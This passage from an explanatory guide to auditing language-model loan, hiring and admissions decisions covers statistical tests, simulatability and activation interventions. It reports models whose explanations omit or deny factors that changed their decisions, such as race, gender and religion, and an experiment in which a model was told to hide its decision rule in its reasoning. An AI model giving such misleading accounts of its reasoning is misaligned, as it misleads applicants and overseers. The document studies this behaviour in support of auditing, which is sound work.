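Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. The counts below are invented but produce about the same shift as the religion finding.

| | Minority version approved | Minority version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Majority version approved | 1,200 | 131 |
| Majority version refused | 224 | 945 |

In 2,145 of the 2,500 pairs, the model made the same decision on both versions. Those pairs can't show which version it favours, so the test uses only the other 355. If religion had no effect, chance reversals would be equally likely in either direction, and the auditor would expect about 178 each way. The test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

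χ² = (224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 93² / 355 ≈ 24.4

For a single factor, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value as high as 24.4 less than once in a million tests. The formula is an approximation and is less accurate when there are few reversals. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a variant called the mid-p test, which performs well in small and moderate samples.

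Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it compares each applicant with an altered copy of the same file. In the table, the model approves 57.0 percent of the minority versions and 53.2 percent of the majority versions. If these rates came from two separate groups of 2,500 applicants, the corresponding statistic would be only about 7, because the groups might also differ in income or debt.

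This probably explains an apparent contradiction in the published results. Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 findings as significant, but 17 of them have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. The researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two separate groups. Their interval for the religion finding runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, whereas a paired calculation on the invented counts gives about 2.2 to 5.2. A factor that passes McNemar's test at their strict threshold should also have a paired interval that excludes zero, so the published intervals are a weak reason to doubt those 17 findings. An auditor should report paired intervals instead.

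### How many files the search needs

Testing many factors produces false alarms. To limit them, the researchers use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of factors tested. With 40 factors, each one needs a p-value below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, which means a χ² above about 10.4 instead of 3.84. The religion result would pass easily, but weaker effects would need more files to pass.

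An auditor can estimate the number in advance from three quantities: the smallest shift worth detecting (δ), the share of pairs expected to reverse (ψ), and the desired chance of detecting the shift if it exists, called the power. A common formula is:

n = (z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here z₁ depends on the threshold and z₂ on the power. Suppose the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point shift and expects 14 percent of pairs to reverse. This would mean 8.5 percent reversing one way and 5.5 percent the other. For a single factor, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84:

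n = (1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √0.1391)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,220 pairs

With 40 factors, z₁ rises to about 3.23 and the number of pairs rises to about 2,570. Each pair has two versions, so testing all 40 factors on that many files takes more than 200,000 responses. Even for a single factor, detecting a shift as small as 2 points would take more than 2,700 pairs.

The researchers can stop testing a factor halfway through and report it if its effect is already very strong. Because repeated checks can produce false alarms, they demand much stronger evidence at that point. With 40 factors, the halfway significance threshold is about 0.000005 instead of 0.00125. They also drop a factor if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent. They estimate that stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole study still used about 2.3 million responses to edited files and cost roughly $5,000,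 or $97 per finding.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 factors per model and estimate that their usual samples could reliably detect shifts of 4 to 5 points. The average shift they found was 3.4 points, so they probably missed many others of about that size. They describe their estimates as lower bounds, which is true of the number of findings, but the sizes are more likely to be too large. If the true shift is 3 points, one sample may show 2 and another 4, and only the second may pass the strict threshold. An auditor who needs an accurate size should measure the shift again on new files.

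### Gender, race and language

The search found effects of gender and race in all three tasks that the explanations didn't mention. It also found several factors that earlier researchers had not tested on these decisions.

| Factor and direction | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, favouring women | 5 models | 5 models | 3 models |
| Race or ethnicity, favouring minorities | 5 models | 2 models | 4 models |
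| Religion, favouring minorities | None | 1 model | None |
| Spanish fluency, favouring speakers | 1 model | None | None |
| Good English, favouring fluent writers | None | 3 models | None |
| Formal tone, favouring formal writing | None | 2 models | None |

Most shifts were about 3 to 5 points, with a full range of 1.5 to 6. The total of 52 counts some influences several times, because the researchers tested different ways of signalling the same thing. "None" in the table can also mean that a model cited the factor too often for it to count as unstated. Karvonen and Marks had earlier tested gender and race by hand on the same résumés and found larger shifts, of 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute their smaller shifts partly to having the models reason before deciding.

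Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid discrimination may have overcorrected them, but they stress that they have no direct evidence for this. They tested only one occupation in hiring, so the results don't show whether the models would favour women for every job.

Results from newer models are mostly similar. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants from 0 to 100 and varied explicit labels such as "White" and "woman". In the credit task, women scored an average of 0.53 points higher than men, and Black applicants 0.94 points higher than White ones. But four of the 18 models didn't favour Black applicants for credit, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower than White ones. An auditor therefore can't assume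 which group a particular model favours. Chupilkin asked only for scores, so these results don't show what the models' explanations would have left out.

Spanish fluency is the most surprising new factor, but the evidence for why it matters is weak. QwQ-32B accepted 4 percentage points more candidates when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To see whether models valued languages in general, the researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models. Spanish had the largest effects in three of them, and the researchers concluded that ethnic or cultural associations probably played a part. But the four models didn't include QwQ-32B, the comparison used only 200 pairs per language, and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The published example is also weak evidence that explanations leave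 Spanish out, because the response that accepts the candidate praises her "bilingualism".

A model can cite a factor in one task and leave it out in another. In loan decisions, three models favoured applicants who wrote good English but didn't give this as a reason. In hiring, English proficiency produced a shift of 21.5 points, and the tested model cited it in 79 percent of its responses. An audit of a bank's recruitment system therefore can't replace an audit of its lending system, even if both use the same model.

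### When a factor counts as unstated

Arcuschin and colleagues chose the 30 percent limit as a compromise, partly to allow for mistakes by the judge model. Among factors with at least one reversal, models cited about a quarter of the factors in no more than 10 percent of cases, and more than half in over 50 percent of cases. Only 8 percent of these factors were cited in between 20 and 40 percent of cases, so moving the limit slightly would have changed few results. A strict auditor might want a limit of 10 percent, though, which the religion finding would not meet.

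The search also misses some omissions because of the limit. Suppose religion reversed 100 decisions and the model cited it in 40 of the explanations. The search would discard religion as a stated factor, even though 60 applicants received explanations that didn't mention it. An auditor should keep a list of the discarded factors and report how often the explanations cite each one.

A more serious problem is that the definition counts denials as citations. If a model writes that an applicant's ethnicity is "not a factor", the search treats ethnicity as stated. This suits a search for factors that a reader would never notice, but a false denial misleads an applicant more than silence does. Grok 4.1 Fast often inferred applicants' backgrounds from their names and sometimes dismissed those backgrounds as irrelevant to lending. The search discarded many factors for Grok because it mentioned them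 so often. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model but acknowledge that the underlying influences still exist.

*Value Leakage* (2026) avoids this problem by putting admissions and denials in separate categories. In one experiment, models that were supposed to choose activities at random favoured certain options. They rarely admitted this and instead presented the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness. An auditor could similarly sort explanations into those that give religion as a reason, those that deny its influence and those that don't mention it.

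A language model did the sorting for Arcuschin and colleagues too. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and the model agreed with them 84 percent of the time. It tended to count a factor as cited when the humans did not, for example by treating any mention of a loan's purpose as a reason for the decision. Such errors make the search discard real findings more often than they create false ones. The best model they tried for this task reached 90 percent, so an auditor could easily improve on their choice.

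### One answer for each version

The researchers collected only one response to each version of a file, with random variation switched on, so some decisions probably reversed by chance. These reversals should be about equally common in both directions, so they don't create a false overall shift, but they make it impossible to tell which individual reversals the factor caused. The applicant in the published religion example might have received two different decisions even if both versions of the file had given the same religion.

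Chance reversals also distort the citation rate. In the invented counts, 131 of the 355 reversals favoured the majority version. If all 131 happened by chance, about the same number in the other direction probably did too, which leaves 93 that religion caused. Claude cited religion in 12.4 percent of reversals, or 44 of the 355. If all 44 were among the 93, the citation rate for decisions that religion really changed would be 47 percent, well above the limit. This is an extreme case, and the true rate could also be close to 12 percent. The published data on single responses aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

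An auditor can find out by rerunning the pairs that reversed. Running both versions of all 355 pairs 20 times would take 14,200 responses, far fewer than the original search. The auditor could then calculate the citation rate for only the files on which religion consistently changes the decision. The extra runs would also identify individual applicants whose explanations left out religion even though it affected the decision.

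### Edits that change more than one thing

Researchers can attribute a shift to religion only if the two versions differ in no other relevant way. The judge model rejected 42 percent of the proposed factors because the automated edits changed too much else. For example, lengthening a résumé usually added achievements, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a model preferred longer résumés or better candidates.

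Some flawed edits probably got through. In a published example about writing style, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casual loan application and approved a formal one, but the applicants' reasons for borrowing also differed. The casual applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wanted a "much-needed" holiday with his family. The model might have responded to the family or the need for rest instead of the tone. The editing model can also give applicants unlikely combinations of traits. In the religion example, the applicant had a Hispanic-sounding name, Miguel Garcia, and one version said he was Hindu. A model might react to that unusual combination as well as to the religion.

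A single set of edits can also give a misleading estimate of a small effect, because the result depends partly on the exact wording. Arcuschin and colleagues had the editing model rewrite the pairs for nine hiring factors three times and tested each set on Gemma 3 12B, with random variation in its answers switched off. The direction of each factor's effect stayed the same, but for one gender factor the shift was 2.0 points with two sets of edits and 0.2 with the third.

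Rejecting bad edits protects against false findings, but it leaves the factors those edits were meant to test untested. The researchers dropped one age-related hiring factor because the edits that made candidates seem older also gave them more experience. A report that then listed no effect of age would be misleading. The auditor should list the rejected factors separately and try to write better edits for the important ones. For age, that might mean changing only the year of a degree.

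### Factors that nobody proposes

The search can't find a factor that the second model doesn't propose. That model reads only 30 files, so it may miss a phrase or postcode that appears in one application out of 500. Repeating the search can also give different results. In five runs on the loan files with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers found a gender effect every time, effects of English proficiency and formal tone in four runs, and an effect of minority ethnicity in only two. Each effect had the same direction in every run where it appeared.

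The researchers also tested whether the search could find factors they had planted. They told Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to some factor and to hide this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of 40 such hidden rules. When they told the model to state the rule openly, the search correctly discarded all 40. But each hidden rule told the model to approve or reject every application the rule covered, which is much easier to detect than a 3-point shift. The researchers also planted only factors that the search had already proposed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search finds new ones.

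Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, look for unknown influences without relying on another model to guess what might matter. They studied models that judge which of two responses is better, using more than 27,000 pairs of responses. They turned the texts into numerical representations, extracted recurring features, and looked for features that predicted the judges' choices. A feature can predict decisions without causing them, so an auditor could use such a method to find possible factors and then test them with edited pairs. The auditor should also add factors suggested by loan officers or found in complaints or earlier audits. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues allows such additions.

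### Names, dialect and explicit labels

An auditor who wants to test the effect of race has to decide how to signal it. The file could state that the applicant is Black, give a name more common among Black Americans, or contain text in African American English. Researchers often use only one of these signals, known as cues, and treat the result as the effect of race.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this practice on 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked three models for advice about healthcare, salaries and legal problems, in cases where race and gender should not have affected the answer. The researchers signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue indicated that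 Black users received better outcomes and another indicated the opposite, both by margins too large to attribute to chance. The gender cues also gave contradictory results in eight of the nine combinations.

They then used the direction that most cues showed in each comparison as a reference. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with that reference 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. The majority may be wrong, so these figures measure inconsistency rather than error. Advice also differs from a loan decision, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on one cue.

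The results disagree partly because models don't always recognise the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified 99.3 percent of users with an explicit Black label, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent when the cue was a name, depending on the list of names. If a test finds no effect of names, the model may seldom have connected those names with race. Dialect raises a different problem because it also changes grammar and formality. OLMo2-7B never inferred that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in those of the other two models. The model may have responded only to the style of writing, but an applicant who writes that way would still be affected.

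Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found similar differences between labels and names. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 kinds of request, including applications for mortgages and jobs, in English and Dutch. In Dutch, an explicit African-American label raised the odds that GPT-4o would say yes by about 50 percent compared with a European-American one. Names chosen to suggest the same background raised the odds by only about 5 percent. For Moroccan applicants in English, names made the larger difference, about 23 percent compared with about 1 percent for labels.

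The right cues depend on what the lender's files contain. US lenders generally can't ask about race, so an explicit label would test the model on information it rarely receives. Names and writing style are more realistic cues. An auditor should use several lists of names, since a name can also suggest age or social class. Explicit labels are still useful for checking whether the model responds to race when it is stated outright. The auditor should report the result for each cue separately, because effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

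### From a shift to a finding of discrimination

Arcuschin and colleagues describe each detected factor as a candidate for further auditing, "not as a finding of discrimination". Some factors might be legitimate. An employer may reasonably prefer a candidate who speaks Spanish, even if the advertisement didn't mention it. Preferring formal writing in a loan application is harder to justify. Tone isn't a protected attribute, but the preference would matter more legally if it disadvantaged a protected group, such as people of a particular national origin.

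Religion is different because US credit law protects it, for majority faiths as well as minority ones. But the 3.7-point shift doesn't show that any lender broke the law. The researchers invented the applications, wrote the instructions and added a sentence that a real application would seldom contain. An actual lender might use fixed cut-offs or have loan officers review the recommendations. The size of the shift also depends on how many applications are borderline, since one sentence is unlikely to change the decision on an applicant with excellent or very poor finances.

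To support a legal claim, the auditor would need to repeat the test on the lender's own system, using real files and the cues they contain. The auditor would also need to establish whether the model's recommendation affected the final decision. Lawyers could then assess whether the difference is unlawful and whether the lender has a defence.

A factor the model states openly can also be unlawful, but the search discards it. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. The model cited location in every decision that changed, so the researchers excluded it from their findings. Under the Illinois rule on zip codes, an auditor would still have to investigate how the model used the address.

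## Measuring whether the explanation predicts other decisions

An auditor can also test how well an explanation helps a reader predict the system's other decisions. If repayments led the model to refuse the van loan, knowing this should help someone guess what the model will do with a similar file that has lower repayments. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's decisions, and measuring it requires only black-box access.

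### From the same case to similar cases

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to explanations written in ordinary language. An observer, usually a small language model standing in for a person, guessed another model's answer to a question with and without the explanation. The more the explanation improved the observer's accuracy, the higher it scored.

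Explanations are hard to test this way because they often reveal the model's answer. An observer who reads "Her repayments leave no room for another loan" can tell that the model refused, even if the real reason was the postcode. Hase and colleagues estimated that even explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. They therefore divided the cases by whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone, measured how much the explanation improved the observer's predictions in each group, and averaged the two results.

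In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead had observers use a model's explanation to predict its answers to different questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one test, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be hard to find.

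When readers could use GPT-4's explanation of one general-knowledge answer to infer its answer to a similar question, they were right 81 to 84 percent of the time. This accuracy had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.01). But the accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because if a model gives the same answer to most similar questions, readers could often guess correctly without any explanation.

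### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues combine the two approaches by testing predictions about similar cases both with and without the explanation. Their method has five steps:

1. The model under test decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers choose a comparison case that differs from the first in one or two respects.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case, the decision and the comparison case, and guesses how the tested model will decide the comparison case.
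4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation added.
5. The tested model decides the comparison case, and the researchers check both guesses.

They repeat this for many cases and calculate the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets a model's decision right on 70 percent of loan files without the explanations and 78 percent with them. The gain is (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanations removed about 27 percent of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative gain means the predictor did worse with them.

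Because the score is divided by the room for improvement, the same rise scores higher when fewer errors remain. A rise from 90 to 98 percent would score 0.80. The score is also less reliable when the starting accuracy is high. At 95 percent, a chance difference of one point moves it by 0.20. An auditor should therefore report both accuracies with the score.

An auditor could use the same design to compare a model's own reasons with those from a separate explanation tool. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) similarly compares reasons that models write with written descriptions of each input's measured influence.

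### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven public datasets. Three datasets covered medical diagnosis or prognosis. The other four covered which employees were likely to resign, personal income, responses to bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every decision had two possible answers. Five models served as predictors.

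The explanations improved the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a gain of 35 percent of the possible improvement. This is substantial, but the predictors still guessed wrong in almost a fifth of cases.

Explanations became steadily more useful with model size among the Qwen 3 models, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest of all. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28 percent. Among the Qwen models, short explanations written for users also helped more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long. So if a lender shows its loan officers only a short explanation, they may miss less than the difference in length suggests.

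Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict a different decision whenever a case changed. When the decision stayed the same, one predictor predicted a change 35 percent of the time without the explanation and 18 percent with it. The explanation helps because a reader who learns that repayments mattered most has less reason to expect a new job title to reverse the decision. But better predictors benefit less from this correction. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12, although this comparison is rough because the stronger two judged far fewer cases.

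In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar difference on general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. People also predicted better with explanations, which matters more to a loan applicant than whether models do. Because the score depends on the reader as well as the explanation, an auditor who compares two lending systems should use the same predictors for both.

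### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model under test. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations |
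|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One case shows how a model's own explanation can predict its decisions better than another model's explanation can. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude stressed her low salary and junior position. In the comparison case, she had been there longer and had a higher degree, but her salary and position were the same. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the comparison case when they were given that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they were given the other model's.

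The difference was statistically reliable in every model family, but explanations borrowed from other models still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. The score therefore mostly reflects reasoning that many models share.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have access to information about themselves that an outsider couldn't get from their inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the other models were explaining their own decisions and hadn't studied those of the model they replaced. An outsider who had seen thousands of GPT-5.2's decisions might have explained them just as well, so a fair test would give the outsider that record.

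### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. They report how often this happened for ten models. It happened in 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13 percent for the smallest Gemma model, and between about 6 and 9 percent for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

These rates probably overstate how often explanations caused the errors. They include cases the predictors would have gotten wrong anyway. The tested model also decided each comparison case only once, so the rates include cases in which its answer varied by chance. But chance doesn't explain most of the predictors' errors. The researchers ran two open models repeatedly and calculated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have scored 78 percent for one and 91 percent for the other. The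 actual scores were about 35 percent.

One misleading explanation concerned a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. If it continued, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The men and women had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course was generally better than swerving into people outside the car. When the researchers swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, although it had justified the first by a principle of not actively causing harm.

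A rule against swerving applies equally to men and women, so it can't explain both answers. GPT-5.2 gave a neutral reason that its next decision contradicted, like the lender in the bouncer problem who treats two otherwise identical applicants differently. In both versions its choice killed the men, which suggests that gender mattered. But an auditor would need to repeat both versions many times to rule out chance, and try other dilemmas to establish a general preference.

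The moral dilemmas also had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diabetes. For all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, the explanations of these dilemmas made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30 percent. In a separate experiment with questions about social stereotypes, two models scored only 3 and 9 percent, although both had scored about 35 percent overall. Two sets of questions are too few to show that explanations are generally worse when social groups are involved, but they are a good reason for an auditor not to rely on an average over unrelated tasks.

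### Small influences behind a high score

A high score shows that explanations carry useful information about a model's decisions, but it doesn't show that they include every reason. Suppose an auditor tests a lender's system on 1,000 comparison files. Without the explanations, the predictor gets 700 right. The explanations describe accurately how the system weighs income, debts and employment, and with their help the predictor gets 960 right. In the other 40 files, the applicant's ethnicity reversed the decision, and no explanation mentioned it. The score is:

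(0.96 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.87

This score is more than twice the best in the study, even though the system decided 40 cases on an unlawful ground and concealed it every time. If all 40 reversals went against the same group, the shift would be 4 percentage points, about the size of many unstated effects of race and gender that Arcuschin and colleagues found. The system could score 1 if the auditor's comparison files never varied anything that signals ethnicity.

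A false denial counts against the explanation only when the test exposes it. In a summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that writes that it doesn't consider gender or race. An observer would predict the same decision if the applicant's gender were changed, and would be wrong if the decision reversed. If such reversals are rare, they barely lower the average score. The score also doesn't show which errors they caused, so the auditor has to check whether the wrong predictions involve protected attributes.

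### Race and sex in the two kinds of study

Mayne and colleagues also examined which features had changed when an explanation misled every predictor. For each feature, they calculated the relative risk:

relative risk = share of misleading explanations when the feature changed / share when it did not

In the income dataset, the relative risk was 1.60 for education and 1.29 for occupation, but about 1 for race, sex and age. They infer that explanations mislead mainly because it is hard to describe how the relevant facts affect a decision, rather than because of an attempt to hide social bias. This seems to conflict with the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, which repeatedly found effects of race and gender that the models' reasoning seldom mentioned.

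The results are compatible because relative risk compares changes of race with other changes, which also mislead predictors. Suppose race differs in 100 pairs. In four of them, race reverses the decision but the explanation doesn't mention it, so every predictor is wrong. In three more, some other difference misleads every predictor. Suppose also that in 100 other pairs, where race is the same but education or occupation differs, seven explanations mislead every predictor. The relative risk for race is then 7/7 = 1, even though the explanations didn't mention race in any of the four pairs where it reversed the decision. A value of 1 means that explanations mislead about as often when race changes as when it doesn't.

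The search by Arcuschin and colleagues is better suited than relative risk to finding a small effect of race, because it changes one factor at a time and checks whether the reversals favour one group. Relative risk ignores the direction of the reversals, and the comparison cases often differ in two features. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained this mainly by her managerial job. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered. An auditor could find out by changing each one separately.

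The tasks differed too. A model predicting someone's income from 1994 census data can reasonably cite the pay gap between men and women, as Claude did in that explanation, but a model that gave an applicant's sex as a reason to refuse a loan would be admitting discrimination. Mayne and colleagues also told the models to list as many relevant factors as they could, which may have led them to include some they would otherwise have left out. These differences may have made the models more open about race and sex than they would be in a lending decision, but neither study tested this.

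The search also doesn't show that models describe the influence of race less faithfully than the influence of education, because it wasn't designed to compare how misleading the explanations are about different factors. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's explanations hide an effect of ethnicity should test ethnicity separately, even if the explanations predict other decisions well.

### Choosing the comparison cases

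Mayne and colleagues object to changing one fact at a time because this misses combinations of facts and can create implausible people, such as an executive with a salary below $3,000 a month. They therefore used other people in the same dataset as comparison cases, except in the moral dilemmas, which they generated.

The researchers left out anyone with fewer than ten close matches in the data, which excludes people with unusual circumstances. In a lending audit, the same rule could exclude applicants with little credit history or irregular incomes, and the model's explanations may be least reliable for them. The auditor should deliberately include such applicants and report their results separately.

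The distance between the cases matters too. When the researchers allowed more features to differ, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell. Distant cases can also test something other than the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues' study, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain its answer that the hummingbird is heavier, and the observer has to predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A wrong prediction might only mean that the observer didn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

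Hong and Roth compared several ways of writing the new questions, such as replacing a word with a related one or changing "all" to "some". No method gave the largest gain for every model and judge. The auditor should therefore fix the rule for selecting cases in advance, as with the test. The auditor needs one set of real files that differ in ordinary ways and a separate set in which only a protected attribute or a likely proxy changes. A single score for both sets could hide a poor result on the second.

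The datasets were also simpler than most loan files. Each case had few features, and the researchers grouped numbers into ranges. If all repayments between 30 and 40 percent of income fall into one range, the test can't detect that a model refuses everyone above 35 percent. Real files may contain letters or bank statements that don't fit into a table, and a lender may also set an interest rate or write an assessment. The researchers' experiment with written questions about stereotypes shows that the method can work without tables, but they leave open how to extend it to free-text answers. The datasets are well known, and in four explanations Gemini 3 Pro recognised the source of the diabetes questions.

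Mayne and colleagues stress that their score is an average, so a lender's system could score well even if the woman who wanted a van received an unfaithful explanation. To examine her refusal, the auditor could make copies of her file with slightly different debts, income, employment and postcode, and run each one repeatedly. If her explanation led predictors to expect approval whenever repayments fell, but the system kept refusing files from her postcode even when repayments were lower, the auditor would have specific evidence that the explanation had misled her.

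## Checking the explanation against the model's internals

Suppose an auditor has found that changing the postcode on the woman's file cuts refusals from 92 in 100 to 35, and that none of the model's explanations mentions the postcode. The auditor still doesn't know why the postcode matters. The model may associate it with missed repayments, or it may infer the applicant's ethnicity from it, which would be a much more serious finding. Editing the file can't easily show which, because a new postcode could change either inference. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can look for a representation of ethnicity, remove it, and see whether the postcode still changes the decision.

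### Represented or used

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token in the text it processes. Researchers can treat this list, called an activation, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find a direction for gender, researchers run the model on texts about women and similar texts about men, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction, and how far an activation lies along it is called its projection.

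If the projection differs reliably between men and women, the model represents gender. It uses gender in a decision only if changing that representation would change the decision. For example, a model that reads "Ms" at the top of a loan file needs to represent the applicant's gender to write "her repayments", but gender may have no effect on whether it approves the loan. So finding gender in the activations doesn't show that the model discriminates. To test whether the model uses gender, an auditor has to alter the activations while the model runs and compare the decisions.

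### Race and gender in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this kind of test on hiring decisions. They gave models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a short, generic prompt, interview rates hardly differed between the groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

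The gaps depended on the combination of details. When the prompt described Meta, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, but came back when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference. An auditor who tests a model without the employer's instructions could miss such a gap.

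Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision reversed on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. It called her IT skills transferable from government work, but counted his government and military background against him.

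Some of the 63 reversals may have happened by chance. This was also a problem in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, but it matters less here, because if none of the 63 explanations acknowledged race or gender, then none of the reversals that race or gender did cause came with an honest explanation.

### Removing the two directions

Karvonen and Marks could alter the activations of only the four open models, because the developers of the commercial ones don't release the weights. They calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of short, invented scenarios, after rescaling each dimension by how much it normally varies. While a model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

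v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the projection, and b is the midpoint. Suppose texts about White people average 5 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, so b is 3. An activation at 4 then moves to 3, and its position in every direction at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for both attributes, at every layer and every token. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point, and always below 2.5 points.

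They also tested résumés without names, which instead listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same intervention removed most of the gap. This result is more informative than the one for names, because colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. The researchers had calculated the race direction from other signals of race, so removing it should have had little effect on a preference for prestige. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions.

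An auditor could examine the postcode in the same way. The figures in the second row are invented:

| | Refusals with original postcode | Refusals with new postcode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| Ethnicity direction set to the midpoint | 61 | 52 | 9 |

Most of the postcode's effect would then have depended on the ethnicity direction. If the difference had stayed near 57, the postcode would probably have mattered for another reason, such as an association with defaults. But the auditor couldn't have ruled out ethnicity, because the model might also represent it in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

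### What the intervention can disturb

A direction may represent more than the attribute it is named after. Names differ in the age and social class they suggest, so a race direction calculated from names may partly represent those too. Removing it could also damage the model in ways unrelated to race.

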